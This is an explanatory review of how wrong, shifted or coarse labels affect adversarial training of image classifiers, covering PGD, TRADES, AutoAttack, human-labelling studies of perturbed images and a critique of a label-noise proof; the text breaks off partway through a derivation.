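# Label noise and label granularity in adversarial training

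## Labels, attacks and adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, to resist inputs that someone has altered to fool it. An image classifier that recognises dogs almost without fail may classify a dog as a cat after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice. Adversarial training produces such altered images while the classifier is learning and trains it to give each one the original image's label, which the procedure treats as correct. Researchers have studied the alterations much more than the labels. But a label can be wrong in the original data, stop fitting once the image has changed, or be too coarse to teach the classifier features that remain reliable under attack.

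### Logits, probabilities and labels

For an input x, a neural network with K classes computes K numbers, the logits z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and the logits for a picture are 1, 3 and 0. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042, so the network predicts "dog". Training usually measures how bad a prediction is with the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the label in the training set. If the label is "dog", the loss is 0.17. If it is "cat", the loss is 2.17, and the next update will change the network's parameters to raise the probability of "cat" for this picture, because the label is the network's only source of information about what the picture shows.

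A one-hot label puts probability 1 on a single class and 0 on the rest. The true label distribution, P(Y|x), can spread probability over several classes, for example when a blurred photograph could show either a dog or a cat. A soft label can represent that uncertainty. Most training sets nevertheless assign one class per image, and nobody observes the true distribution directly.

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) uses the total variation distance to compare two label distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of classes. For example, a clear picture of a dog might have a true distribution of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 over cat, dog and horse, and an altered version might have 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05. The probability of {cat} rises by 0.35, that of {dog} falls by 0.35, and no set changes by more,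 so the distance is 0.35. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities gives the same number. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no class. The one-hot label "dog" is 0.10 from the true distribution of the clear picture and 0.45 from that of the altered one.

Most experiments on this subject use three collections of small images. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, all greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *THE MNIST DATABASE*). CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including cat, dog and horse, with 10,000 set aside for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 classes of 600 images each. *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, by Krizhevsky, groups those 100 classes into 20 superclasses, so every image has both a "fine" and a "coarse" label.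 A fox, for example, is labelled "fox" and "medium-sized mammals". The grouping is partly for convenience, and Krizhevsky concedes that bears, which are listed under "large carnivores", aren't really carnivores. Findings from such small images may not carry over to large photographs, let alone to text.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation radius

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example relative to an input that the classifier labels correctly. A second input is an adversarial example if the classifier assigns it a different class, if it lies within a distance ε of the first, called the perturbation radius, and if it is still a valid input, which for images means that every pixel value is between 0 and 1. Papers on training often use "adversarial example" for whatever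 the attack returns, including images that the network still classifies correctly.

The radius is meaningful only with a norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and the usual l-infinity radius of 8/255 lets an attacker change each value by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Changing all of them by 8 steps gives an l2 distance of about 1.74. The common l2 radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which lets an attacker change one value by half its range or all 3,072 by a little over 2 steps each. On MNIST, l-infinity attacks usually have a radius of 0.3, nearly a third of the range.

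The definition does not refer to what a person sees in the altered image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) choose the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity. The l-infinity norm approximates this similarity adequately for small radii but fails for large ones. They point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, from which no classifier could recover the class. Smaller perturbations can also produce invalid adversarial examples, in which people no longer recognise the original class. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report some at a radius of 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

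### The training objective

Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, δ for the perturbation, L for the loss, and E for the average over pairs of an input x and its label y. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation within the radius that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the parameters to make the loss small under that perturbation. The inherited label y is the same for every δ, because the objective has no term that would let it change with the image.

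No formula solves the inner problem for a deep network, so in practice an algorithm approximates the solution. The standard choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss when it serves as an attack. Under the l-infinity norm one step is

x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇L) )

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, α is the step size, and Π is a projection that moves anything outside the allowed range back to its edge. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8, a step size of 2 and seven steps, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255. Consider one value that was 100 in the original photograph of a dog and that a random starting perturbation has moved to 107. The network processes the image, the algorithm computes the loss for the label "dog", and a backward pass gives the gradient for each of the 3,072 values. Suppose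 that for this one it is positive, so that a brighter pixel would raise the loss. The step adds 2 and arrives at 109. The allowed range runs from 92 to 108, so the projection sets the value to 108. The other values with a nonzero gradient have moved by 2 as well, up or down, because the step uses only the sign of the gradient and ignores its size. The next step starts from the new image with a fresh gradient.

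After the attack's last step, the training procedure updates the network's parameters as usual, using the resulting image and the original label. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, implies that this update lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks, so Mądry and colleagues rely on their experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. They also tried the fast gradient sign method, a faster attack that takes a single step of size ε. At large radii, networks trained with it overfitted to the narrow set of images it produces and had no resistance to PGD.

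Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training and lowers clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take about nine times as much computation. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network classified 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. Accuracy under attack can decline if training goes on too long, which is called robust overfitting, and label noise is one proposed explanation for it.

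Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a widely used variant under the name TRADES. They split the errors a classifier makes under attack into two groups: inputs it gets wrong even without an attack, and inputs it gets right but which lie so close to a decision boundary that a perturbation can push them across. The loss has a term for each:

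L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises the difference between the network's output on the clean image, f(x), and its output on the perturbed one, f(x′). *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predicted probabilities, which is another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, an easier task, clean accuracy hardly changed.

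The second term no longer contains the label y. The target for the perturbed image is now the network's own prediction on the clean image, so a wrong label affects this target only by changing that prediction. TRADES still assumes, however, that both images should receive the same prediction. Zhang and colleagues' toy example of the trade-off illustrates this assumption. They divide a line into segments of length ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that labels every segment correctly makes no errors on clean inputs but has a robust error of 100%, because a shift of at most ε can move any point into a neighbouring segment. A classifier that always predicts the same class has clean and robust errors of 50%, so it looks more robust. But the shifted point belongs to the neighbouring class, and the first classifier labels it correctly. This prediction counts as a robust error because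 it is compared with the point's original label.

### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy always refers to a particular attack. An attack can miss adversarial examples that a better one would find, so every such figure is an upper bound on the real robustness. PGD on its own can leave that bound far too high. Croce and Hein identify two main causes, the fixed step size, which suits some networks and not others, and the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the predicted probability of the right class approaches 1. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant changes none of the network's decisions, but it makes the network so confident that the gradient PGD follows vanishes.

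Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. A third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and searches at random using only the network's output scores. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without randomised components. For all but one, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. On a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues with a clean accuracy of 81.3%, the cross-entropy attack reduced accuracy only to 79.7%, even with the adaptive step size, while the full ensemble reduced it to 40.2%.

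The gap is much smaller for ordinary adversarially trained networks. Bartoldson and colleagues report a gap of about one point between their 40-step PGD attack and AutoAttack. That is still enough to matter when the only evidence for a new labelling method is an improvement of a point or two against PGD.

AutoAttack can also overestimate a model's robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses it as the standard test, lists one CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack adapted to that model's defence. In the paper *RobustBench*, the organisers invite others to submit such adapted attacks. In a copy of the leaderboard from April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model at radius 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%, while a network with ordinary training had 0.0% and 94.78%. The task is much harder on CIFAR-100,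 which has 100 classes, and the top entry there had a robust accuracy of 42.66% and a clean accuracy of 75.22%.

### Three ways for a label to fail

If an annotator mistakenly labels a training photograph of a spaniel as "cat", the result is a source label error, which exists before any attack and would harm ordinary training as well. Adversarial training adds a complication because the attack uses the same wrong label. The inner maximisation raises the loss for "cat", pushing the image away from what the network classifies as a cat, and the network is then trained to classify the altered image as "cat".

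A perturbation can change a photograph correctly labelled "dog" until it looks like a cat, so the network trains on an image with the wrong label. This is a semantic shift. A shift can also be smaller. If the perturbation only makes the dog harder to tell from a cat, the true label distribution still changes, but the image keeps its original label. The size of the problem depends on the perturbation radius. Checking the original dataset can't reveal it, because each round of training generates new perturbations against the current network.

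Or the label may be "animal", although the breed was available. That label is true, and it remains true if the perturbation makes the spaniel look like a cat. Measured over the classes "animal" and "vehicle", the total variation distance between the label and the true distribution is zero in both cases. What the label lacks is granularity: it gives the network no reason to learn what distinguishes a spaniel from a terrier, or even from a horse. (The breeds are only an illustration. CIFAR-10 stops at "dog", and CIFAR-100 has no dogs.)

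A single image can have more than one of these faults, and each needs a different remedy. An annotator working with coarse classes can still label the spaniel "vehicle", and an attack can then blur the dog. To fix a source label error, someone has to find the image and correct its label or remove it. After a semantic shift, the perturbed image needs its own label, probably a soft one, or a smaller perturbation. Fixing coarse labels requires finer classes and annotators who can apply them. Changing "cat" to "dog" on the spaniel's photograph corrects the source label error, but the perturbed copies will still inherit the corrected label, and the breed will still be missing.

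## When a perturbation changes what people see

Nobody can compute the true label distribution from the pixels, so the practical way to detect a semantic shift is to have people label the image before and after the perturbation. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) represents this reference as an oracle o, a function that returns the correct class of any image. A perturbation Δx is semantic if o(x + Δx) ≠ o(x), and a nuisance if the class stays the same. Because the oracle returns a single class, it can't detect a change that only makes a dog harder to tell from a cat. The share of people who choose each class is a finer measure.

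Suppose 20 people look at a photograph of a dog, and 19 answer "dog" and one answers "cat". An attacker then makes three perturbed versions, and the network classifies all of them as "cat". For version A, people answer exactly as before. The total variation distance between their answers to the original and to the perturbed image is 0, and the attack has fooled only the network. For version B, 11 people answer "dog" and 9 "cat", a distance of 0.40, so the image has become ambiguous. For version C, 2 answer "dog" and 18 "cat", a distance of 0.85, and the image now shows another class. The network's answer is wrong for A, defensible for B and right for C. Robust accuracy counts all three as errors, and adversarial training would teach the network to answer "dog" each time. Dong and colleagues prove that such shifts add noise to the labels that perturbed images inherit from the originals.

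The comparison needs people's answers for the clean photograph too. If they also misread that photograph, the problem is with the photograph or its source label, and the attack may have changed nothing. Viewing time also matters, because people who see a picture for a fraction of a second make mistakes they would correct with a longer look.

### When the class changes and the network's answer does not

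Jacobsen and colleagues describe invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the image's class changes but the network's answer does not, the reverse of the usual kind. They built an invertible network, combined the logits from one ImageNet photograph with all the remaining internal values from another, and computed the image that produces this combination. The result looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. They set no limit on the size of the change. The network had ordinary training, so adversarial training is not the only cause of this fault.

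In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest perturbation that turns an image x into a recognisable member of another class. If the training radius is smaller than ε*, larger changes that mean nothing to people can still fool the network. If it is larger than ε*, the allowed range includes images of another class, and training teaches the network to give them the old label. A better distance measure would solve this in principle, but they prove that constructing one that always agrees with people is as hard as the classification task, because one could use it to classify any image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

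They tested the argument on MNIST. For a given digit, their algorithm slightly rotates and shifts the training images of other digits for the best fit, picks the closest, and alters the original towards it within the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw an image agreed on a new digit. All the participants gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 clean images, so carelessness can't explain the results.

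| Limit on the perturbation | Images that changed class for people | Ordinary network agrees with people | Network trained with PGD at radius 0.3 agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed (median 25) | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| l-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| l-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The last two columns cover only images whose most common human label had changed. At 0.3, the usual MNIST radius, about a fifth of the images changed class, and the adversarially trained network matched the new human label on none of them. The other two rows exceed the radius it was trained for. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks at l-infinity radii from 0 to 0.4, and those trained at larger radii matched the human labels less often. A network trained at 0.2 did worse than the undefended one on images perturbed by 0.3 or more, so adversarial training can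 make a network keep the old label even when perturbations are larger than those used in training.

Even a correct proof of robustness doesn't help here, because it concerns the label inherited from the original image. One network was proven to keep its answer on 87% of the MNIST test images under any perturbation of up to 0.4. On 100 images from the automated attack, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time and people's labels 63% of the time. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand within the same limit, and the network agreed with people on only 12% of them.

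A network can learn such behaviour without losing clean accuracy because MNIST contains features that predict the digit and survive large perturbations but have little to do with the digit's shape. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well. Rotating and shifting the training images weakened these features and brought the networks' behaviour closer to people's, although networks trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended network.

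MNIST is an extreme case, with simple shapes and a large radius. For natural photographs, Tramèr and colleagues give examples but no count. They replace the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple at an l2 distance of 19, while a random perturbation of the same size is invisible. For CIFAR-10, they cite work in which l-infinity changes of 25/255, about three times the usual radius, reliably misled human labellers. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained for norm-bounded robustness are more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), it is still an open question whether robustness to small perturbations also helps against much larger ones that leave the network's label unchanged.

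### Invalid images in the CIFAR-10 benchmark

The most detailed evidence at the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 comes from Bartoldson and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, their best network, the RobustBench leader with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research group labelled the perturbed version of each misclassified image, choosing one of the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high, and then labelled the clean version. GPT-4 labelled the perturbed versions as a fourth rater.

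The three people were on average 25% less accurate on the perturbed images than on the clean ones, and each was at least 21% less accurate. GPT-4 labeled 44.12% of the perturbed images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy on the whole perturbed test set by assuming that people would label the other 7,371 images correctly. This gives an average of 90.46% for people, and the same assumption gives 85.31% for GPT-4.

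They call an image valid, meaning it still fits its label, if at least two of the four raters chose the original class or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images are valid and 727, or 7.3% of the test set, are invalid. They call an invalid image deceptive if the network and a majority of the raters made the same wrong choice. Roughly 280 of the invalid images (39%) are deceptive, including one in which a horse had come to look like a dog. The other invalid images are ambiguous and show no clear object. The often-quoted "10%" is the average error rate of the human raters, not the share of invalid images.

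With the invalid images removed, the network classifies 7,371 of 9,273 correctly, and its robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. The corresponding estimate for people rises to 96.46%. The raters saw only images that the network had misclassified, so removing the invalid ones could only raise its score. Nearly three quarters of the 2,629 misclassified images remain valid, so semantic shift accounts for a minority of the network's errors.

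The reliability of the figure of 727 depends first on the clean images. The network's clean accuracy is 93.68%, so it misclassified 632 of the 2,629 images before any attack, and some of these are probably hard to recognise or mislabelled in CIFAR-10. People also made mistakes on the clean versions. The 90.46% estimate implies that the average rater labelled about 64% of the perturbed images correctly. If perturbation lowered accuracy by 25%, average accuracy on the clean versions was between 85% and 89%, depending on whether the 25% is a proportion or a difference in percentage points. The average rater would then have mislabelled 300 to 400 images without any perturbation, a third or more of the roughly 950 errors behind the "10%". The attack would account for errors on about 6% of the test set. The validity rule has the same weakness, because it compares people's answers with the original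 label and not with their answers for the clean image.

Other features of the study lower its count of invalid images. One confident rater can make an image count as valid even if everyone else saw another class, and a rater who guesses among ten classes will sometimes be right. Nobody checked the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that their estimate doesn't show how well people would do if an attack targeted them directly. The three raters are also a poor sample of human observers, because they belonged to the team that proposed the explanation, knew the dataset, and knew that the images were perturbed. The study establishes that invalid images exist at 8/255 and probably number in the hundreds, but independent raters are needed to confirm the exact count.

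Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves to the performance of networks of different sizes, trained on different amounts and qualities of synthetic data, and extended them to unlimited resources. Robust accuracy levelled off near 90%, close to the human estimate, and they see this as support for that estimate. But this is a long extrapolation from networks of at most 316 million parameters, and it uses accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack instead of AutoAttack. The human estimate also comes from three raters, so the agreement could be partly luck.

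All of this concerns test images. For adversarial training, it matters more whether the weaker attacks used during training also produce invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues give a single example. After the ten-step PGD attack they used in training, a photograph labelled "horse" looked to people like a horse, a dog or something in between. This shows that the problem can occur, but one image is not enough to estimate how often.

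### Other experiments with human viewers

Whether people share the network's mistakes depends heavily on the experiment. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people ImageNet pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast patterns that cut off further processing. The viewers chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers made the perturbations, which had an l-infinity size of 32/255, by attacking ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye. As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size and texture but removes its effect on networks.

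Adversarial images caused more mistakes than clean or control images. The difference from the control was highly significant for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes. In another test, viewers had only wrong options, such as cat and dog for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", and they chose the target class more often than chance. So the perturbations contain some information about the target class that people can use.

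Elsayed and colleagues argue that the true class had not changed, because viewers with unlimited time generally still recognise the original object. They define a mistake by the clean image's label and assume that small perturbations preserve it. They also concede that the real class is hard to determine when an image is no longer a photograph of any real object. That difficulty is central to finding semantic shifts, because if people change their answers even after unlimited viewing, there is no better standard for judging them wrong.

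Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. In three experiments with nearly 400 online participants each, people saw two versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, for example, people saw an omelette perturbed towards "cat" in one version and "truck" in the other, and picked the more cat-like. The perturbations ranged from 2 to 16 steps out of 255. Even at 2 steps, people chose the version that the networks favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose that version 85.3% of the time.

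That 52% is a reliable bias, but it is hardly a semantic shift. A person can find one omelette slightly more cat-like than another and still be certain that both are omelettes. When participants classified single images, they made few mistakes even at 16 steps. A supplementary test, in which 50 people classified images of cats and dogs with unlimited time, comes closer to showing a shift. At 32 steps, the error rate was 13.5% with adversarial perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbations may only have covered the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog. Either way, some images became harder to recognize, which qualifies the earlier claim that perturbations of this size preserve the class.

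In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that people and networks agreed only weakly on adversarial images, and that agreement varied greatly between participants and between images. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features, helped by a short list of possible answers. When they controlled for the choice of images, the response options and the attack algorithm, agreement fell to near chance.

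Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found an effect too large for this objection to apply. They took ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels in nine classes, such as dog, bird and crab, and perturbed them with attacks on four networks of the same design, one trained ordinarily and three trained adversarially at l2 radii of 1, 3 and 10. The attacks had l2 limits of up to 50. Online, 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among the nine classes. At a limit of 30, perturbations from the network trained at radius 3 led participants to choose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect. When the attack aimed for a particular class, participants chose that class 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Varying the viewing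 time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in such a picture, a perturbation at the limit of 30 changes each value by about 20 steps out of 255, two and a half times the usual l-infinity limit on CIFAR-10. For the network trained at radius 3, the effect on people's choice of the target class already passed 10% at a limit of 9, or about 6 steps per value. Training used perturbations of at most 3, or about 2 steps per value. The results therefore suggest that semantic shifts were uncommon while that network was learning, even though attacks on the finished network can easily cause them.

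More recent evidence at 8/255 is thinner. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a CIFAR-100 classifier that combines several image resolutions. Successful perturbations within the usual limit "not infrequently" affected people as well. Observers overwhelmingly mistook one altered house for a road, and they consistently saw a mountain in an altered picture of the sea. These observations are preliminary, but they come from a different dataset and a different kind of defence than those of Bartoldson and colleagues. Some surveys measure only whether people notice a perturbation. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), for example, participants judged whether bird photographs had been perturbed by 1 to 8 steps, but a person who notices the change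 may still name the bird correctly.

### Why attacks on robust networks change the meaning more

An attack makes whatever changes raise the network's loss most within the size limit. An ordinary network responds strongly to many faint patterns that mean nothing to people. Adding a small amount of these patterns is enough to change its answer, so the attack doesn't need to alter a dog's ears or muzzle. Adversarial training penalises the network for relying on those patterns. An adversarially trained network still responds to features that take larger changes to disturb, such as outlines and distinctive textures, many of which people also use. An attack on such a network has to alter these features, so people see the change.

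Gaziv and colleagues provide the best evidence for this account because they varied only the training, keeping the starting pictures and perturbation limits the same for every network. Perturbations from the network trained at radius 3 affected people more than those from the network trained at radius 1. Training at radius 10 brought no further gain and made the perturbations less effective for their size, so more robustness does not always mean closer agreement with people. The agreement was incomplete even at the best radius, since people needed perturbations about twice as large as a comparable network did for the same disruption.

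Less formal observations support the same conclusion. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), the perturbations needed to fool an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network seem more meaningful than those for an ordinary one. A ship altered by an l2 distance of 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, though this impression was not tested with viewers. Elsayed and colleagues noticed a related effect without adversarial training. A cat perturbed towards "dog" looked more like a dog when the attack had to fool ten networks than when it had to fool only one. Patterns that work on only one network are of little use against ten, so the attack has to rely on features that the networks share with each other and apparently with people.

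If this explanation is right, the problem should grow as adversarial training succeeds. Early in training, the attack can raise the loss with meaningless patterns, which leave the inherited label correct. Later, more of its perturbations should change what the image shows, so the inherited label should become less reliable even though the radius stays the same. This is an inference from attacks on finished networks. Testing it would require people to label perturbed images from different stages of training. Bartoldson and colleagues propose changing the attack so that it produces only images that still fit their labels.

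### Whether the distance between classes rules out a shift

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang and colleagues measured the distances between images of different classes in four datasets and found them much larger than the usual perturbation radius. This looks like a strong objection, because if no perturbation can move an image of a cat as far as the nearest image of a dog, the cat label should still be correct.

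Yang and colleagues' theorem concerns r-separated data, in which any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart. On such data, a classifier that gives every point the class of the nearest image in the data is correct on every clean image and robust to perturbations smaller than r. A perturbed cat image, for example, is still within r of the original and more than r from every dog image, so the classifier still labels it "cat". Nothing in the data therefore forces a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In Zhang and colleagues' toy example with alternating segments, by contrast, the two classes touch. Yang and colleagues also built neural networks with high accuracy and robustness on some of the datasets, to show that real networks can achieve both.

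But separation is a property of the images in the dataset, and a perturbed image is usually not one of them. Its distance from the nearest photograph of a dog is a poor guide to whether people would see a dog in it. Tramèr and colleagues turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and the resulting image was in neither the training set nor the test set. The nearest-image classifier would find it very close to the original 3 and label it a 3. Robust accuracy counts that label as correct, even though people would read the image as a 5. Tramèr and colleagues similarly argue that a network can be trained to fit labels at a radius larger than ε* only because the dataset leaves out many of the images that people could classify.

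Separation between classes prevents contradictory labels within the radius r. If the allowed ranges around a cat and a dog overlapped, the same perturbed image could receive both labels in training, and no network could fit both. When the classes are separated, a sufficiently flexible network can fit every inherited label, including the label "horse" on an image in which people see a dog.

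## How a copied label becomes label noise, and whether that explains robust overfitting

Dong and colleagues argue that adversarial training constantly produces labels that no longer match the image, and that these labels cause robust overfitting. They offer a proof that copying labels creates label noise, and experiments that link the noise to overfitting. The experiments are more convincing than the proof, but other explanations also account for many of the results.

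### The proof

Dong and colleagues assume that annotators of the clean data make no mistakes, and they treat a picture's true label as a random draw from its true label distribution. If many blurred pictures each have a 0.9 probability of being a dog and a 0.1 probability of being a cat, about nine in ten will be labeled "dog" and the rest "cat", and all these labels count as correct. The data quality, q, is the average, over all pictures, of the probability that a picture's true distribution gives to its assigned label. It is 1 if every picture is unmistakable.

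The attack then moves the true distribution. Dong and colleagues start with an ideal attacker who knows that distribution and takes one step of size ε in the direction that lowers the true probability of the label y fastest. Their Lemma 4.1 gives a minimum for the total variation distance between the true distributions before and after the step:

distance ≥ (ε/2) · (1 − p_y) · (σ_m / L) − (ε²/4) · σ_M

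Here p_y is the true probability of class y for the clean image, and L limits how fast that probability can change as the image changes. The curvature of p_y, measured by the eigenvalues of its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), lies between σ_m and σ_M everywhere within the radius.

The derivation starts with the drop in p_y, because the distance is at least half of that drop. The distance is actually at least the whole drop, so the bound could be twice as large. For a small step, the drop is about ε times the size of the gradient of p_y, and the ε² term allows for curvature. The gradient can't be tiny if p_y is well below 1, because the image is then some way from the nearest image with p_y = 1. The gradient is zero at that nearest image, and a curvature of at least σ_m makes the gradient grow with distance from it.

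The perturbed images inherit the label distribution of the clean ones, although the perturbation has changed their true label distribution. Lemma 4.2 shows that if the distributions of inherited and true labels are a distance d apart, at least a fraction d of the inherited labels are wrong. Suppose a perturbation raises the true probability of "cat" from 0.05 to 0.40 in many similar pictures of dogs. Only 5% of them inherit the label "cat", although it is the true label for 40%, so at least 35% of the inherited labels are wrong.

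Theorem 4.3 puts these steps together. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share p_e of wrong labels among N perturbed training images satisfies

p_e ≥ (ε/2) · (1 − q) · (σ_m / L) − (ε²/4) · σ_M − √( log(2/δ) / (2N) )

The last term, which allows for chance, is only 0.6 percentage points for 50,000 images at 95% confidence. At small radii, the guaranteed noise grows with ε and shrinks as data quality rises. At larger radii, the ε² term dominates and the bound falls below zero. This negative value reflects a limit of the approximation and is no reason to expect less noise from large perturbations.

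### Noise in labels that are still the best guess

In Example 4.1 of the paper, each clean image clearly belongs to one class, and the perturbation moves a probability of η from that class to the others in equal parts. This produces label noise of about η. If η is 0.1 for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, about 5,000 labels are wrong in the sense of the theorem.

But nobody could pick out those 5,000 images from the dataset. Every perturbed image still has a probability of 0.9 of belonging to its original class and about 0.011 of belonging to each of the nine others, so the inherited label is the best single label for all 50,000. It is noise only in a statistical sense. If someone drew a new label for each perturbed image from its true distribution, about 5,000 would differ from the inherited ones. The new labels would contain no noise by the paper's definition, although about 5,000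 images would have a less suitable label than before.

In this example, the inherited labels get the degree of confidence wrong. Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on a perturbed image, and 0.9 is correct. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the "dog" logit is the predicted probability minus the target, here 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so training keeps raising the logit. With a soft label of 0.9, the slope would be zero and the prediction would not change. Wrong confidence is a milder error than labeling an image "horse" when people see a dog, but the theorem's total includes both.

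The effect of label noise also depends on which images are mislabelled. Random wrong labels contradict the labels of similar images, so a network can fit them only by memorising individual cases. In Example 4.1, all the perturbed images have the same label, and a network can fit them with a single rule. Labels begin to conflict when perturbed dog images that resemble cats keep the label "dog" in a dataset that also contains cats. So 10% noise as the theorem defines it may be much less harmful than 10% random label noise.

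### Weak points in the proof

Lemma 4.1 requires σ_m to be positive, which means that p_y curves upwards in every direction. The proof also relies on a peak, an image where p_y = 1 and the gradient is zero, and p_y curves downwards around a peak. These requirements conflict because no function can curve upwards all the way from the clean image to such a peak. Reading σ_m as the size of the curvature, whatever its sign, removes the conflict near the peak, but the curvature must then be nonzero in every direction. An image with 3,072 values can surely change in some directions without any effect on what it shows, and a single flat direction makes both σ_m and the leading term zero.

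Part of the result still holds because the intermediate step, a distance of at least ε/2 times the size of the gradient minus the ε² term, does not need σ_m. Label noise therefore follows wherever a small change to the image noticeably changes its true label distribution. But the proof no longer links label noise to data quality, because the factor 1 − q enters only together with σ_m.

When the clean labels are certain, 1 − q is zero, so the leading term vanishes even if σ_m is positive, and only negative terms remain. In Example 4.1, which is such a case, Dong and colleagues assume a shift that the theorem would not predict and work out its consequences. For photographs that people recognise without hesitation, the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

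Real attackers don't know the true distribution either, and follow the gradient of the network. To cover this case, Dong and colleagues prove in Lemma 4.4 that the predictions of an adversarially trained network come close to the true distribution for most training images. The bound on the error has two terms:

error ≤ √( κ · M · K · log(2/δ) / (2N) ) + ( (3/2 − 1/K) · L_θ + L ) · ρε

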